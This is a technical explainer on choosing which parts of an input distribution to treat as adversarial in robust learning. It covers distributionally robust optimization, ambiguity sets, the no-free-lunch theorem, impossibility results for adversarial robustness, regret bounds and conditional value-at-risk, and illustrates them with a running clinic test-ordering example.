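# Choosing which parts of an input distribution to treat as adversarial in robust learning

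## What it means to treat part of a distribution as adversarial

Robust learning aims to build machine learning models that keep working when the cases they meet in use differ from the cases they learned from. The designer usually assumes that some aspect of the new cases will be as bad as it can be, then picks a model that still performs tolerably. The designer can't assume this about every aspect at once, because then no model would do better than any other. So every robust method involves a choice, stated or not, about which aspects to treat as adversarial.

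### Inputs, labels and average risk

An *input* is whatever a model receives, such as a scan, a loan application, or a row in a hospital database. Its *label* is the correct answer, such as whether the patient has the disease. A *loss* function scores each prediction against the label. The simplest one gives 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The *input distribution* describes how likely a system is to encounter different inputs together with their labels, which are included because the loss can't be computed without them.

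Write $P$ for that distribution, $f$ for the model and $\ell$ for the loss. The model's *average risk* is its expected loss on $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the error rate. Only a sample from $P$ is available, so ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on that sample.

Take a clinic where 40% of the patients are sick. Doctors there send 90% of the sick and 20% of the healthy for a laboratory test. A model receives one fact about each patient, whether a doctor ordered the test, and it predicts "sick" exactly when a doctor did. Out of 1,000 patients, 400 are sick, and the model misses the 40 of them who got no test. Of the 600 healthy patients it wrongly flags the 120 who did get one. That makes 160 errors, or

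$$0.4\times 0.1 + 0.6\times 0.2 = 16\%.$$

The model is crude, but the pattern it relies on is a real worry in medicine. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) base their running example on it in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*. The mere fact that somebody ordered a test helps predict disease, so a model may come to depend on how doctors order tests.

The 16% figure applies only to that clinic and those doctors. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution a model is trained on and the one it is used on. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) cites earlier results in vision, language modelling and question answering in which even the best models of their day lost much of their performance under shift. Overfitting is a different problem, in which a model does badly on new data from the *same* distribution.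 To separate the two, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) computes all its scores on held-out data, including those for the training distribution.

In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that learned to spot abnormal lung scans from images made before 2019. COVID-19 then produced scans unlike any in the training data, but what counted as an abnormal scan did not change. In a *Y|X shift*, the relation changes, so the same input X goes with a different label Y, or with the same labels in different proportions.

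### The worst case over a set of distributions

Average risk needs one distribution. To plan for a shift, a designer can write down a whole set of distributions that the model might meet, called the *ambiguity set* (some papers say "uncertainty set"). The model's *worst-case risk* is its highest average risk on any member of the set. *Distributionally robust optimization*, or DRO, means choosing the model for which this highest value is lowest:

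$$\min_{f}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set and $Q$ is a candidate distribution from it. For each model, the inner part of the formula finds the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ on which that model does worst. The outer part then selects the model whose worst result is least bad.

A set with two members is enough to show how the formula works. The first is the clinic above. The second also has 40% sick patients, but its doctors routinely test 90% of everyone who walks in. A deterministic model that receives only the test order can follow four rules.

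| Rule | Error at the first clinic | Error at the routine-testing clinic | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sick" exactly when a doctor ordered a test | 16% | 58% | 58% |
| Always "healthy" | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Always "sick" | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "Sick" exactly when no doctor ordered a test | 84% | 42% | 84% |

Ordinary training on the first clinic's records leads to the first rule. The min-max formula leads to the second, which ignores its input and makes 24 percentage points more errors at the clinic the data came from. The 40% in the second row depends on the assumption, built into the ambiguity set, that both clinics have the same share of sick patients. If the set also allowed that share to vary, the row would change.

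The word "adversarial" comes from the inner maximum, which works as if an opponent looked at the finished model and then chose the distribution that hurts it most. No actual opponent is required. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), calls the inner maximum "nature's subproblem", and the applications it traces back to the 1950s mostly involve uncertainty about the distribution rather than someone trying to cause harm. The survey credits Herbert Scarf with the first problem of this type, in 1958, in which a newsvendor must decide how many papers to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's ambiguity set contained every demand distribution with that mean and variance. As the survey explains, very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so such a set always includes some that plentiful past data would rule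 out.

A later construction uses the set of all distributions within a certain distance of the training distribution, for some chosen way of measuring distance between distributions. That maximum distance is the set's *radius*. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) calls it the adversary budget, and lists as one requirement for a good ambiguity set that its members remain realistic.

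The size of the set matters a great deal, and *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes how the two extremes reduce to familiar problems. If the set holds a single distribution, there is nothing to maximise over, and the formula becomes ordinary average risk. If the set holds every possible distribution, only the worst outcome counts, because some distribution in the set puts all its weight there. Nearly all the practical questions are about sets between these extremes, and they concern the shape of the set as much as its size.

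(The inner maximum is also useful by itself. Thams and colleagues take a model that somebody has already trained and compute its worst-case loss, without trying to train a better one. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic model is in roughly that position.)

### Splitting a distribution into components

A ball around the training distribution lets everything move a little. A designer may instead have reason to think that one thing will move a lot and the rest hardly at all, and to express that, the distribution has to come apart into pieces. The chain rule of probability does this. With $Y$ for disease and $O$ for the test order, the clinic's distribution is

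$$P(Y,O) = P(Y)\,P(O\mid Y).$$

Each factor is a *component*. The first is prevalence, which is how common the disease is among the patients: 40%. The second is test ordering given disease, and it holds two numbers, the 90% for the sick and the 20% for the healthy. If $\pi$ stands for prevalence, $s$ for the share of the sick whom doctors test and $h$ for the share of the healthy whom they test, the model's error is

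$$\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)h,$$

and any change at all in this small world is a change in one or more of those three numbers.

To treat a component as adversarial is to let it take its most harmful value within stated bounds, while the other components stay as the data show them. If the designer distrusts test ordering and trusts prevalence, the ambiguity set becomes

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\,P(Y)\,Q(O\mid Y)\ :\ Q(O\mid Y)\in\mathcal{B}\,\},$$

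where $\mathcal{B}$ is the range of ordering habits the designer is prepared to contemplate. With wide enough bounds, the routine-testing clinic belongs to this set. A clinic in the middle of an epidemic doesn't, however wide the bounds, because its prevalence is different.

Real records have many more variables than two, but the recipe carries over. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, ask the user to sort the variables into three groups: immutable ones $Z$, whose distribution stays put; mutable ones $W$, which may change given $Z$; and the remainder $V$. The distribution then factors as

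$$P(V\mid W,Z)\,P(W\mid Z)\,P(Z),$$

and only the middle factor gives way to a new one, $Q(W\mid Z)$. Their medical example puts test orders in $W$ and the patient information that doctors go by in $Z$. The sorting makes a visible difference. When they searched for the worst covariate shift for a real diagnostic model, the answer was a population with a markedly different spread of ages. When they searched for the worst change in test ordering alone, the ages stayed as they were. Somebody who wanted to know about a change in doctors' habits would have got an answer about a change of patients from the first search.

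The bounds on how much a component can change are as much a part of the assumption as the choice of component. Thams and colleagues note that if test ordering can change without limit in their example, the most harmful policy is to test every healthy patient and no sick ones. No hospital orders tests this way, so the researchers use bounds to exclude such cases.

A distribution can be factored in more than one way. The clinic's distribution also equals $P(O)\,P(Y\mid O)$, the probability that doctors order a test times the probability of disease given whether they ordered one. At the first clinic, doctors test 48% of all patients; 75% of the tested patients are sick, and about 8% of the untested. At the routine-testing clinic, doctors test 90% of all patients, and 40% of both the tested and the untested are sick. So this change alters one component of the first factorisation but both components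 of the second. It is also a Y|X shift, since the test order is the model's input, so a method that guards only against covariate shift would not cover it. Thams and colleagues make this point about methods that hold $P(Y\mid X)$ fixed.

The choice of factorisation depends on what the designer thinks could change by itself. A new hospital policy can alter how doctors order tests without altering who is ill, which is a reason to write the clinic's distribution with $P(O\mid Y)$ as a factor. Thams and colleagues instead start from a factorisation that lumps age together with test results. When they alter only how doctors order tests, the shifted distribution implies that the patients' ages have changed too. The worst case can still be computed, but it doesn't correspond to anything that could happen in a hospital, because no laboratory policy changes patients' ages.

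There is no single "worst-case assumption". A commenter who co-wrote *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) argued that "there are many choices of what facet of the environment is worst-case". The comment appeared under *worst case thinking in ai alignment*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, and disagreed with a reader who had suggested that the worst case is the second-simplest assumption anyone can make about the world, after the best case. The commenter uses the term *partial specification* for making statistical assumptions about some aspects of a distribution and none about the rest.

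### Adversarial distributions and adversarial inputs

Much of the literature uses "adversarial" for something narrower. An adversarial example, in Kuhn and colleagues' description, is an existing data point that somebody has altered in order to mislead a model: a photograph, say, with a few pixels changed so that the classifier gets it wrong. The *perturbation set* $A(x)$ of an input $x$ is the collection of altered versions that the adversary may put in its place. The quantity to minimise is then

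$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

The maximum is now inside the expectation. Cases are still drawn from $P$ with their labels, but the adversary can alter each one separately. In the clinic, the adversary would be someone who edits a patient's record to hide a test order. A change in doctors' habits, by contrast, leaves every record accurate and changes only the proportions in which records appear.

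The two ideas overlap. If the adversary replaces every input with its most damaging version, the result is a new distribution, so a perturbation set amounts to a restricted kind of ambiguity set. The labels stay fixed, so changing the inputs cannot, for example, raise the prevalence of a disease. And if the permitted changes are small, the set leaves out inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues describe spammers who get explicit images past a filter by laying a large coloured rectangle over them, a visible change that defences against imperceptible changes were not designed to cover.

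### Six positions on what to guard

Researchers have answered the question of which part to treat as adversarial in six main ways.

1. Guard a ball around the training data, so that every distribution within a chosen radius counts as possible; this is one of the main constructions in Kuhn and colleagues' survey.
2. Name one component that is likely to change, as Subbaswamy and colleagues do with test ordering, and hold the others fixed.
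3. Assume as little as possible, for instance only that certain variables are independent given the label, as in the work of Steinhardt and Liang, and allow the worst about everything else.
4. Accept any input whatsoever but permit *abstention*, meaning that the model may decline to predict and pass the case to a person, which is close to the approach of Goldwasser and colleagues.
5. Guard whatever an opponent controls, on the basis of a *threat model* that states what the opponent wants, knows and can change; Shlegeris, in *worst case thinking in ai alignment*, separates this situation from one where bad outcomes are merely common.
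6. Look at which parts have shifted before, with tools like the one in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* that separate changes in X from changes in Y given X, and guard those.

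## Why a learner cannot assume the worst about everything

Under all six positions, the learner trusts part of the distribution. Labelled examples give no information about other inputs unless the learner assumes some connection between them. The *no-free-lunch theorem* is the formal version of this claim.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a model can receive $2m$ different inputs, all equally likely, and a fixed rule labels each input 0 or 1. A learning algorithm receives $m$ examples with their correct labels and returns a model. Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory Lecture 4*, proves that for every algorithm there is a rule on which its expected error is at least 1/4. This holds without distribution shift, since new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.

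The proof doesn't search for the hard rule directly. It draws a rule at random, tossing a fair coin for the label of each input. The $m$ examples cover at most $m$ of the $2m$ inputs, so a new case has at least an even chance of being an input the algorithm never saw. The label of such an input came from its own coin toss, which had no influence on any training label. The model's prediction is therefore wrong half the time, however the algorithm arrived at it. Averaged over all rules,

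$$\text{expected error}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14 .$$

An average can't be larger than every number that goes into it, so at least one rule gives an expected error of 1/4 or more.

Harvey shows that on the hard rule, the algorithm's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, so the average error of 1/4 can't come from just a few unusual training samples. If samples with an error of at least 1/8 were any rarer, the average would be below $\tfrac17\times 1+\tfrac67\times\tfrac18=\tfrac14$, even if the error were 1 on all of them and almost 1/8 on the rest.

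With far more than $2m$ possible inputs, the algorithm has not seen nearly any new case before, and the bound climbs towards 1/2. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, state the theorem in this form: for any sample size and any classifier, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors, yet the classifier does hardly better than guessing. Realistic records can easily have this many possible values. The clinic's model received one yes-or-no fact per patient, but 20 such facts would give 1,048,576 possible records. If all are equally likely, 1,000 training patients cover less than 0.1% of them, and for some rule the expected error is above 49.9%.

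(The mathematics is not in dispute. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised the standard textbook version.)

The table shows a small example with two kinds of patient, A and B, that never appeared in training. Within each kind, all patients have the same correct label. The columns are the four combinations of predictions a model could make for A and B, and each cell gives the number of errors.

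| Correct labels of A, B | Predicts healthy, healthy | Predicts healthy, sick | Predicts sick, healthy | Predicts sick, sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| healthy, healthy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| healthy, sick | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| sick, healthy | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| sick, sick | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Average* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Worst* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average row is the no-free-lunch theorem. The worst row is the same difficulty as robust learning meets it.

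### Real labels are not coin tosses

The proof treats every labelling rule as equally probable, and most of those rules have no pattern. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call such cases artificial, and hold that learning is only possible once a designer excludes them. One way to exclude them is to assume that inputs close to each other tend to have similar labels. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example then works well where the assumption holds and fails badly where it doesn't. In *Lower Bounds / No Free Lunch*, Sutherland (2023) replies to those who read the theorem as a case against science that "the world is not uniformly random". People know from experience that some kinds of rule have worked better than others.

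It would be too quick to conclude that the theorem depends on the uniform average and goes away with it. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, stresses that the results reach further. A *prior* assigns probabilities to the possible rules before any data arrive. For any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many priors under which the first generalises better as priors under which the second does. So the observation that real labels aren't uniform favours no algorithm by itself. The designer also needs a reason to think that they depart from uniformity in a direction that suits the algorithm. (Wolpert adds that there are many "free lunch" theorems as well.)

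Sutherland's notes give error bounds for learning under the assumption that the true rule belongs to a restricted set. The *VC dimension* $d$ of a set of rules is the largest number of inputs on which those rules can produce every possible labelling. If the true rule belongs to a set with VC dimension $d$, an algorithm that picks the rule in the set with the fewest training errors gets an error of roughly $d/m$ from $m$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee much better, because for each one there is a distribution on which its error exceeds $(d-1)/(32m)$ with probability at least 1%. Under this assumption, the error shrinks as examples accumulate, which the unrestricted theorem rules out until the examples have covered most of the inputs.

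The theory doesn't determine which set of rules to assume, though. Given a set of sensible rules and a patternless labelling, reversing every rule's answer wherever the labelling is 1 produces a set of patternless rules with exactly the same VC dimension. Sutherland connects this to David Hume's problem of induction, that no number of past sunrises proves the next one from first principles. A designer therefore has to choose the trusted part of the distribution using knowledge of the subject, such as how a hospital works.

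### The same argument under shift

In the proof, the algorithm was guaranteed to be tested on some familiar inputs. Under distribution shift, the new distribution may consist entirely of inputs that never occurred in training. If the ambiguity set allows any mix of inputs, and any labels on the unseen ones, then for every deterministic model it contains a distribution confined to unseen inputs whose labels are all the opposite of the model's predictions. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use this inverse labelling in their account of the theorem. Every deterministic model therefore has a worst-case risk of 100%, so the min-max formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

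A milder set of possible distributions keeps the input frequencies fixed and lets only the labels of unseen inputs vary. Every model that fits the training data perfectly then has the same worst-case risk, which is the probability of meeting an unseen input. Assuming covariate shift, where the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed, doesn't solve this, because that relation was never observed for unseen inputs.

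The clinic shows how little it takes. Let its prevalence and its two testing rates vary without limit.

- The rule "sick exactly when a doctor ordered a test" is wrong about everyone if doctors test all the healthy and none of the sick.
- The reverse rule is wrong about everyone if doctors test exactly the sick.
- "Always healthy" is wrong about everyone if every patient is sick, and "always sick" if none is.

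If the learner can no longer trust the prevalence, the error of "always healthy" is no longer capped at 40%. The only improvement left is to ignore the record and toss a coin, which gives an expected error of 50% on every distribution. This is the min-max solution, and the learner can reach it without any data.

### One changed entry

Researchers have proved similar results for adversaries who alter inputs, including some very weak ones. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) study inputs made of $n$ bits, each recording a yes-or-no fact. The adversary may flip up to a fixed number of bits, so the perturbation set $A(x)$ contains every input within that many flips of $x$.

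The result depends on what counts as an error. Let $f$ be the model and $c$ the true rule. Two definitions are in common use:

$$\Pr_x\big[\exists x'\in A(x): f(x')\ne c(x)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_x\big[\exists x'\in A(x): f(x')\ne c(x')\big].$$

The left-hand version requires the model to give the altered record the original's label. That suits a photograph with a few changed pixels, but it can count correct answers as mistakes. Suppose the correct label is 1 exactly when an odd number of certain bits are 1. Flipping one of those bits changes the correct label, so the true rule has a robust risk of 100%. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore use the right-hand version, which requires the model to give the label that is correct for the altered record.

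Even so, they prove that with a single flip allowed, no non-trivial set of rules is efficiently learnable in a *distribution-free* way, meaning by an algorithm that must succeed whatever distribution the inputs come from. Efficiently means that the number of examples needed may grow only polynomially with $n$ and with the accuracy and confidence required; computing time is unlimited. Almost every set of interest is non-trivial. The trivial sets contain either a single rule or two rules that disagree on every input, so one example is enough to tell which is correct.

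Their simplest case can be described with hospital records. Suppose each record has one entry for whether a doctor ordered a test and another for whether the hospital billed for one, and the two agree in every real record. Either patients are sick exactly when the "ordered" entry is yes, or they are sick exactly when the "billed" entry is yes. No amount of data can show which rule is correct, because both fit every real record. A model that follows either entry has zero ordinary error. Now suppose an adversary changes one entry so that the record becomes "ordered, not billed". The two rules give different answers for this record, so any answer the model gives is wrong under one of them. The adversary can create such a mismatch from any real record by changing one entry. Under at least one of the two rules, it can therefore fool the model on at least half of all records.

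The proof constructs a distribution in the same way for other sets of rules. It starts with two rules that agree on some record but disagree after one flip, then concentrates the distribution so heavily around that record that a sample of polynomial size probably contains no record on which they disagree.

Much of the difficulty comes from a distribution designed to hide it. Gourdeau and colleagues rule out such distributions by assuming that two records one flip apart never differ in probability by more than a fixed factor. The hospital example breaks this condition because its matching records are common and its mismatched ones have probability zero. Under the condition, a textbook algorithm robustly learns rules of the form "sick exactly when every fact on this list holds", provided the number of flips the adversary can make grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$.

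Past that point, learning fails again, even when all records are equally likely. A rule with 40 facts on its list holds for about one record in a trillion, so no realistic sample contains a sick patient. Two such rules with no facts in common therefore give the same labels on the sample, but an adversary who can flip 20 bits can often turn a record into one on which the rules disagree.

A learner can also get around the impossibility result if it can make up records and request their correct labels, which lets it learn these list rules exactly. In the hospital example, an expert would say whether a patient with a test ordered but not billed is sick. The result therefore constrains an algorithm that only observes patients much more than one that can also consult an expert or rely on a believable assumption about the distribution.

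### Small changes to many features

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2019) derives an impossibility result for well-behaved distributions. It opens with a problem from Tsipras and colleagues in which each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 70% of the time, and many weak features, each shifted towards the label by a tiny amount $\eta$. A model that averages the weak features can be right almost always, but an adversary who may move every feature by $2\eta$ can reverse all the weak shifts at once. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any model with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has accuracy of at most $7\delta/3$ under this attack. For 99% ordinary accuracy, that means at most 2.3%. A model that uses only the strong feature scores 70% with or without the adversary, because the change is too small to turn a $+1$ into a $-1$. The designer therefore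 has to decide which features to trust.

Dohmatob's general theorem has two conditions. One is that the model makes at least some errors on the class of inputs in question. The other concerns the distribution $\mu$ of inputs in that class, which must satisfy *Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality*: for every other distribution $\nu$ whose density relative to $\mu$ exists,

$$W_2(\nu,\mu)\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)} .$$

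Here $W_2$ measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, and KL, the relative entropy, measures how distinguishable the two are. The constant $\sigma$ behaves like the natural noise level of the class. Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions on spheres, and smooth enough transformations of either satisfy the inequality.

The inequality has a geometric consequence. Take any set of inputs that isn't extremely improbable; almost everything else in the class lies close to it. The proof applies this to the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. If the model's error on the class is $e$, the critical distance is

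$$\varepsilon^*=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/e)},$$

and an adversary who can move inputs by $\varepsilon\ge\varepsilon^*$ leaves an accuracy of at most $\exp\!\big(-(\varepsilon-\varepsilon^*)^2/2\sigma^2\big)$.

For a model with an error of 1%, the critical change $\varepsilon^*$ is about $3\sigma$, which is very large for a single measurement. But when the adversary may alter each of $p$ features separately, the critical change per feature is $\varepsilon^*/\sqrt p$, which is only 3% of $\sigma$ with 10,000 features. If the adversary alters each feature by up to twice that amount, the model's accuracy can fall from 99% to at most 1%.

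It is much less clear how many real problems meet the conditions. The theorem assumes that the inputs of each class form a smooth surface, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no records like the clinic's. It also weakens when a class falls into separate clumps, because if a model's mistakes all lie in one clump, no small change to an input in a distant clump will reach them.

Dohmatob checked the prediction on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network that was 98% accurate. As the permitted change per pixel grew, accuracy fell slowly and then collapsed to chance, as the theorem predicts. This is weak evidence that the digits satisfy the inequality, because an ordinary network might well collapse under attack for other reasons. Dohmatob asks for more extensive experiments.

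The two impossibility results are compatible, even though Gourdeau and colleagues find robust learning possible when all records are equally likely, because they concern attacks of different sizes. Gourdeau and colleagues cite a result of Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody for the same uniform distribution, in which flips on the order of $\sqrt n$ can raise the error from 1% to 50%. For large $n$ that is far more than $\log n$. At the end of their papers, Gourdeau and colleagues suspect that requiring correctness on every record near a given one "is asking for too much", and Dohmatob suggests that the usual attack models give the adversary too much freedom. Relaxing the requirement or restricting the adversary would narrow what the designer treats as adversarial.

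### The best worst case and an acceptable one

In a comment on Buck Shlegeris's 2021 essay on worst-case thinking, Jacob Steinhardt pointed out that a designer can choose among many facets of a problem to treat as worst-case. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem as his reason, writing that solving a machine learning problem under worst-case assumptions is usually impossible. He did not object to making one particular facet worst-case.

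AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* attributes a seemingly opposite reply to the alignment researcher David Dalrymple, who says worst-case problems are "so easy it's trivial" because brute-force search is already worst-case optimal. In the clinic example, nothing beats 50%, so tossing a coin is optimal, and finding that solution took no work. The answer in the thread was that people want an acceptable solution, and the min-max solution is usually unacceptably bad.

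These claims are consistent if we distinguish optimising from satisficing. To *optimise* for the worst case is to find the model with the lowest worst-case risk, however high that is. To *satisfice* is to find a model whose worst-case risk stays within a limit fixed beforehand. Suppose the hospital will accept at most 20% errors at both the original clinic and the one with routine testing. Optimising only requires comparing four numbers and picking "always healthy", at 40%. Satisficing is impossible because no rule meets the limit at both clinics. For the original clinic alone it is easy, since following the test order gives 16% errors.

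A further comment explained why optimising for the worst case can be simpler than optimising for the average, while satisficing is harder in the worst case. For each model, a single distribution determines the worst case, whereas the average depends on all of them. But a model's average performance over the set is never worse than its worst performance, so any model that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, and the reverse is not always true. Worst-case optimising also stops being simpler when a method combines some statistical assumptions with worst-case ones, as in Steinhardt's own work. Steinhardt called that much harder than working with the data at hand, and Dalrymple agreed.

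An intermediate standard, raised in the same discussion, is to optimise a quantile. For example, a hospital might ask for at most 20% errors at 95% of the clinics where it could install the model. The model would not have to meet this limit in the most extreme cases, but somebody would have to specify how probable the different clinics are, which a worst-case method does not require.

### Low regret as a worst-case goal

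One commenter replied that good predictions in the worst case are impossible, but that low regret in the worst case is a sensible goal. *Regret* is the number of errors the learner makes minus the number the best single expert makes on the same cases, where the experts are a fixed group of advisers.

Suppose the hospital sends its model to a clinic nobody has studied, and the experts are the four rules from before. Each rule starts with a weight of 1. For each patient, the learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. When the true diagnosis comes back, the learner multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by 0.9. For $N$ experts, $T$ patients and $\eta=-\ln 0.9\approx 0.105$, a standard bound is

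$$\mathbb{E}[\text{errors}]\ \le\ \text{errors of the best expert}+\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The term with $\ln N$ accounts for extra errors from not knowing at the start which rule is best, and the term with $T$ accounts for those from reacting to errors that were only bad luck. With four rules and 1,000 patients, each term is about 13, so the learner's expected number of errors is at most about 26 more than the best rule's. The bound holds for any sequence of patients, even one that an opponent arranges, as long as the opponent can't foresee the learner's random picks.

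If the new clinic resembles the original one, the best rule makes 160 errors on average, and the learner makes at most about 186. If the new clinic has routine testing, the best rule averages 400 errors and the learner at most about 426. The min-max choice, "always healthy", averages 400 in both cases. Compared with that choice, the learner averages at most about 26 more errors at a clinic with routine testing and at least about 214 fewer at one like the original, without being told which kind of clinic it is in.

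A learner can have low regret and still make many errors. At the routine-testing clinic, it may be wrong about more than four patients in ten, because all four experts are poor there. The regret bound also depends on feedback, and a diagnostic model may never receive the outcome for a patient sent home because it classified them as healthy. Because the bound covers the total and counts every error as 1, it doesn't protect against a single mistake that does far more harm than the others.

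Adding experts can improve the best one, but it also raises the bound on how many more errors the learner makes than that expert. To cover every possible rule on records with 20 facts, the learner would need $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ experts. Even with the best choice of $\eta$, the bound then allows about 19,000 extra errors on 1,000 patients.

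## Guarding against every distribution near the training data

A designer who doesn't know what will change can still assume that the total change will be limited. The ambiguity set is then a ball around the training distribution, and it includes any small enough shift, whether the change is in the patients, the doctors, the disease or all three.

The case for guarding against a whole ball around the training distribution is strongest when nobody can say in advance how a new setting will differ. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that methods for adapting a model to a new setting need data from it, which usually don't exist before the model is in use. Methods that protect particular groups need to know who belongs to which group. A ball requires neither the data nor the group labels, and if the new distribution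 lies inside it, the model's average risk there can't exceed its worst-case risk over the ball.

The guarantee also covers causes that nobody recorded. Suppose the link between test orders and disease depends on which doctors are on duty, and the records don't say who was. A new rota changes the joint distribution of test orders and diagnoses, and the ball covers the result if it is close enough to the old one. (Duchi and Namkoong leave open which changes in a hidden cause correspond to a given radius.)

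### Moment, divergence and Wasserstein sets

The oldest ambiguity sets are *moment sets* rather than balls. A moment set, such as Scarf's for the newsvendor, fixes a few averages and leaves the shape of the distribution free. Suppose the clinic uses 100 test kits a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and stocks 130. That stock is three standard deviations above the mean, so if daily use follows a normal distribution, it exceeds 130 on about one day in 740.

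The moment set allows far worse. Let $Z$ be the day's use, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so that $Z$ has mean 0 and variance 1. For any $a>0$, the quantity $(Z+a)^2/(k+a)^2$ is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever $Z\ge k$. Therefore

$$\Pr(Z\ge k)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Z+a)^2]}{(k+a)^2}=\frac{1+a^2}{(k+a)^2},$$

and choosing $a=1/k$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, at $1/(1+k^2)$. For $k=3$ that is $1/(1+9)=10\%$, some 74 times the normal figure. A clinic reaches this bound if it needs 130 kits on one day in ten and about 97 on each of the others.

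The moment set includes this pattern even if the clinic's stock records rule it out. Kuhn and colleagues describe how this weakness led researchers in the 2010s to build sets around the observed data instead. Those sets have a radius, which a designer can shrink as more data comes in.

A *divergence set* limits how unevenly the new distribution reweights the old one. Let $r(x,y)$ be the number of times more common a record is under $Q$ than under $P$. An *f-divergence* is

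$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[f(r(x,y))\big],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Taking $f(t)=t\ln t$ gives relative entropy, and $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives a version of the chi-squared divergence. The set leaves free which records become more common. However large its radius, though, it gives no weight to records that had probability zero in training, so it can't cover an unprecedented kind of lung scan.

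At the routine-testing clinic, healthy patients with a test are 4.5 times as common as at the original clinic, healthy patients without a test are an eighth as common, and the frequencies of sick patients are unchanged. The relative entropy is about 0.69.

A *Wasserstein set* limits how far records have to move. The distance between two distributions is

$$d_W(Q,P)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\|z-z'\|,$$

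where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing records from $Q$ with records from $P$. In words, it is the cost of the cheapest plan for turning one population of records into the other, where moving a record costs its share of the population times the distance it travels. Such a set can contain records that never occurred in training. It bounds the average movement and leaves free which records move and where they go.

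To turn the original clinic into the routine-testing one, we change 420 healthy patients in every 1,000 from untested to tested. If changing one patient's test order counts as a distance of 1, the clinics are 0.42 apart. The designer must also set a distance for changing a diagnosis. The table gives the highest error of each deterministic rule in three balls, each just large enough to contain the routine-testing clinic.

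| Rule | Original clinic | Relative entropy up to 0.69 | Wasserstein up to 0.42, changing a diagnosis costs 1 | Wasserstein up to 0.42, diagnoses fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sick" exactly when a doctor ordered a test | 16% | 69% | 58% | 58% |
| Always "healthy" | 40% | 95% | 82% | 40% |
| Always "sick" | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| "Sick" exactly when no doctor ordered a test | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

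For the first two balls, the min-max formula selects the rule that follows the test order, but it selects "always healthy" when diagnoses can't change. So by choosing a distance, the designer already makes some assumptions about what will change.

### Training on the worst fifth

One divergence set contains every distribution in which no record is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as it was in training. Each one describes a subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training population, so the worst-case risk is the average loss over the worst such subpopulation. In finance, this quantity is called *conditional value-at-risk*.

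Searching through all subpopulations would be hopeless, but there is an equivalent problem with one extra number, $\eta$. For any $\eta$ and any $Q$ in the set,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \eta+\mathbb{E}_Q[(\ell-\eta)_+]\ \le\ \eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+],$$

where $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. The first inequality drops the cases with losses below $\eta$, which could only lower the total. The second uses the limit of $1/\alpha$ on the weights.

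Now set $\eta$ at the loss that separates the worst share $\alpha$ of cases from the rest, and let $Q$ contain only those worst cases. No case in $Q$ has a loss below $\eta$, so the first inequality becomes an equality. Every case with a loss above $\eta$ has the full weight $1/\alpha$, so the second does too. Hence

$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ =\ \inf_{\eta}\Big\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+]+\eta\Big\}.$$

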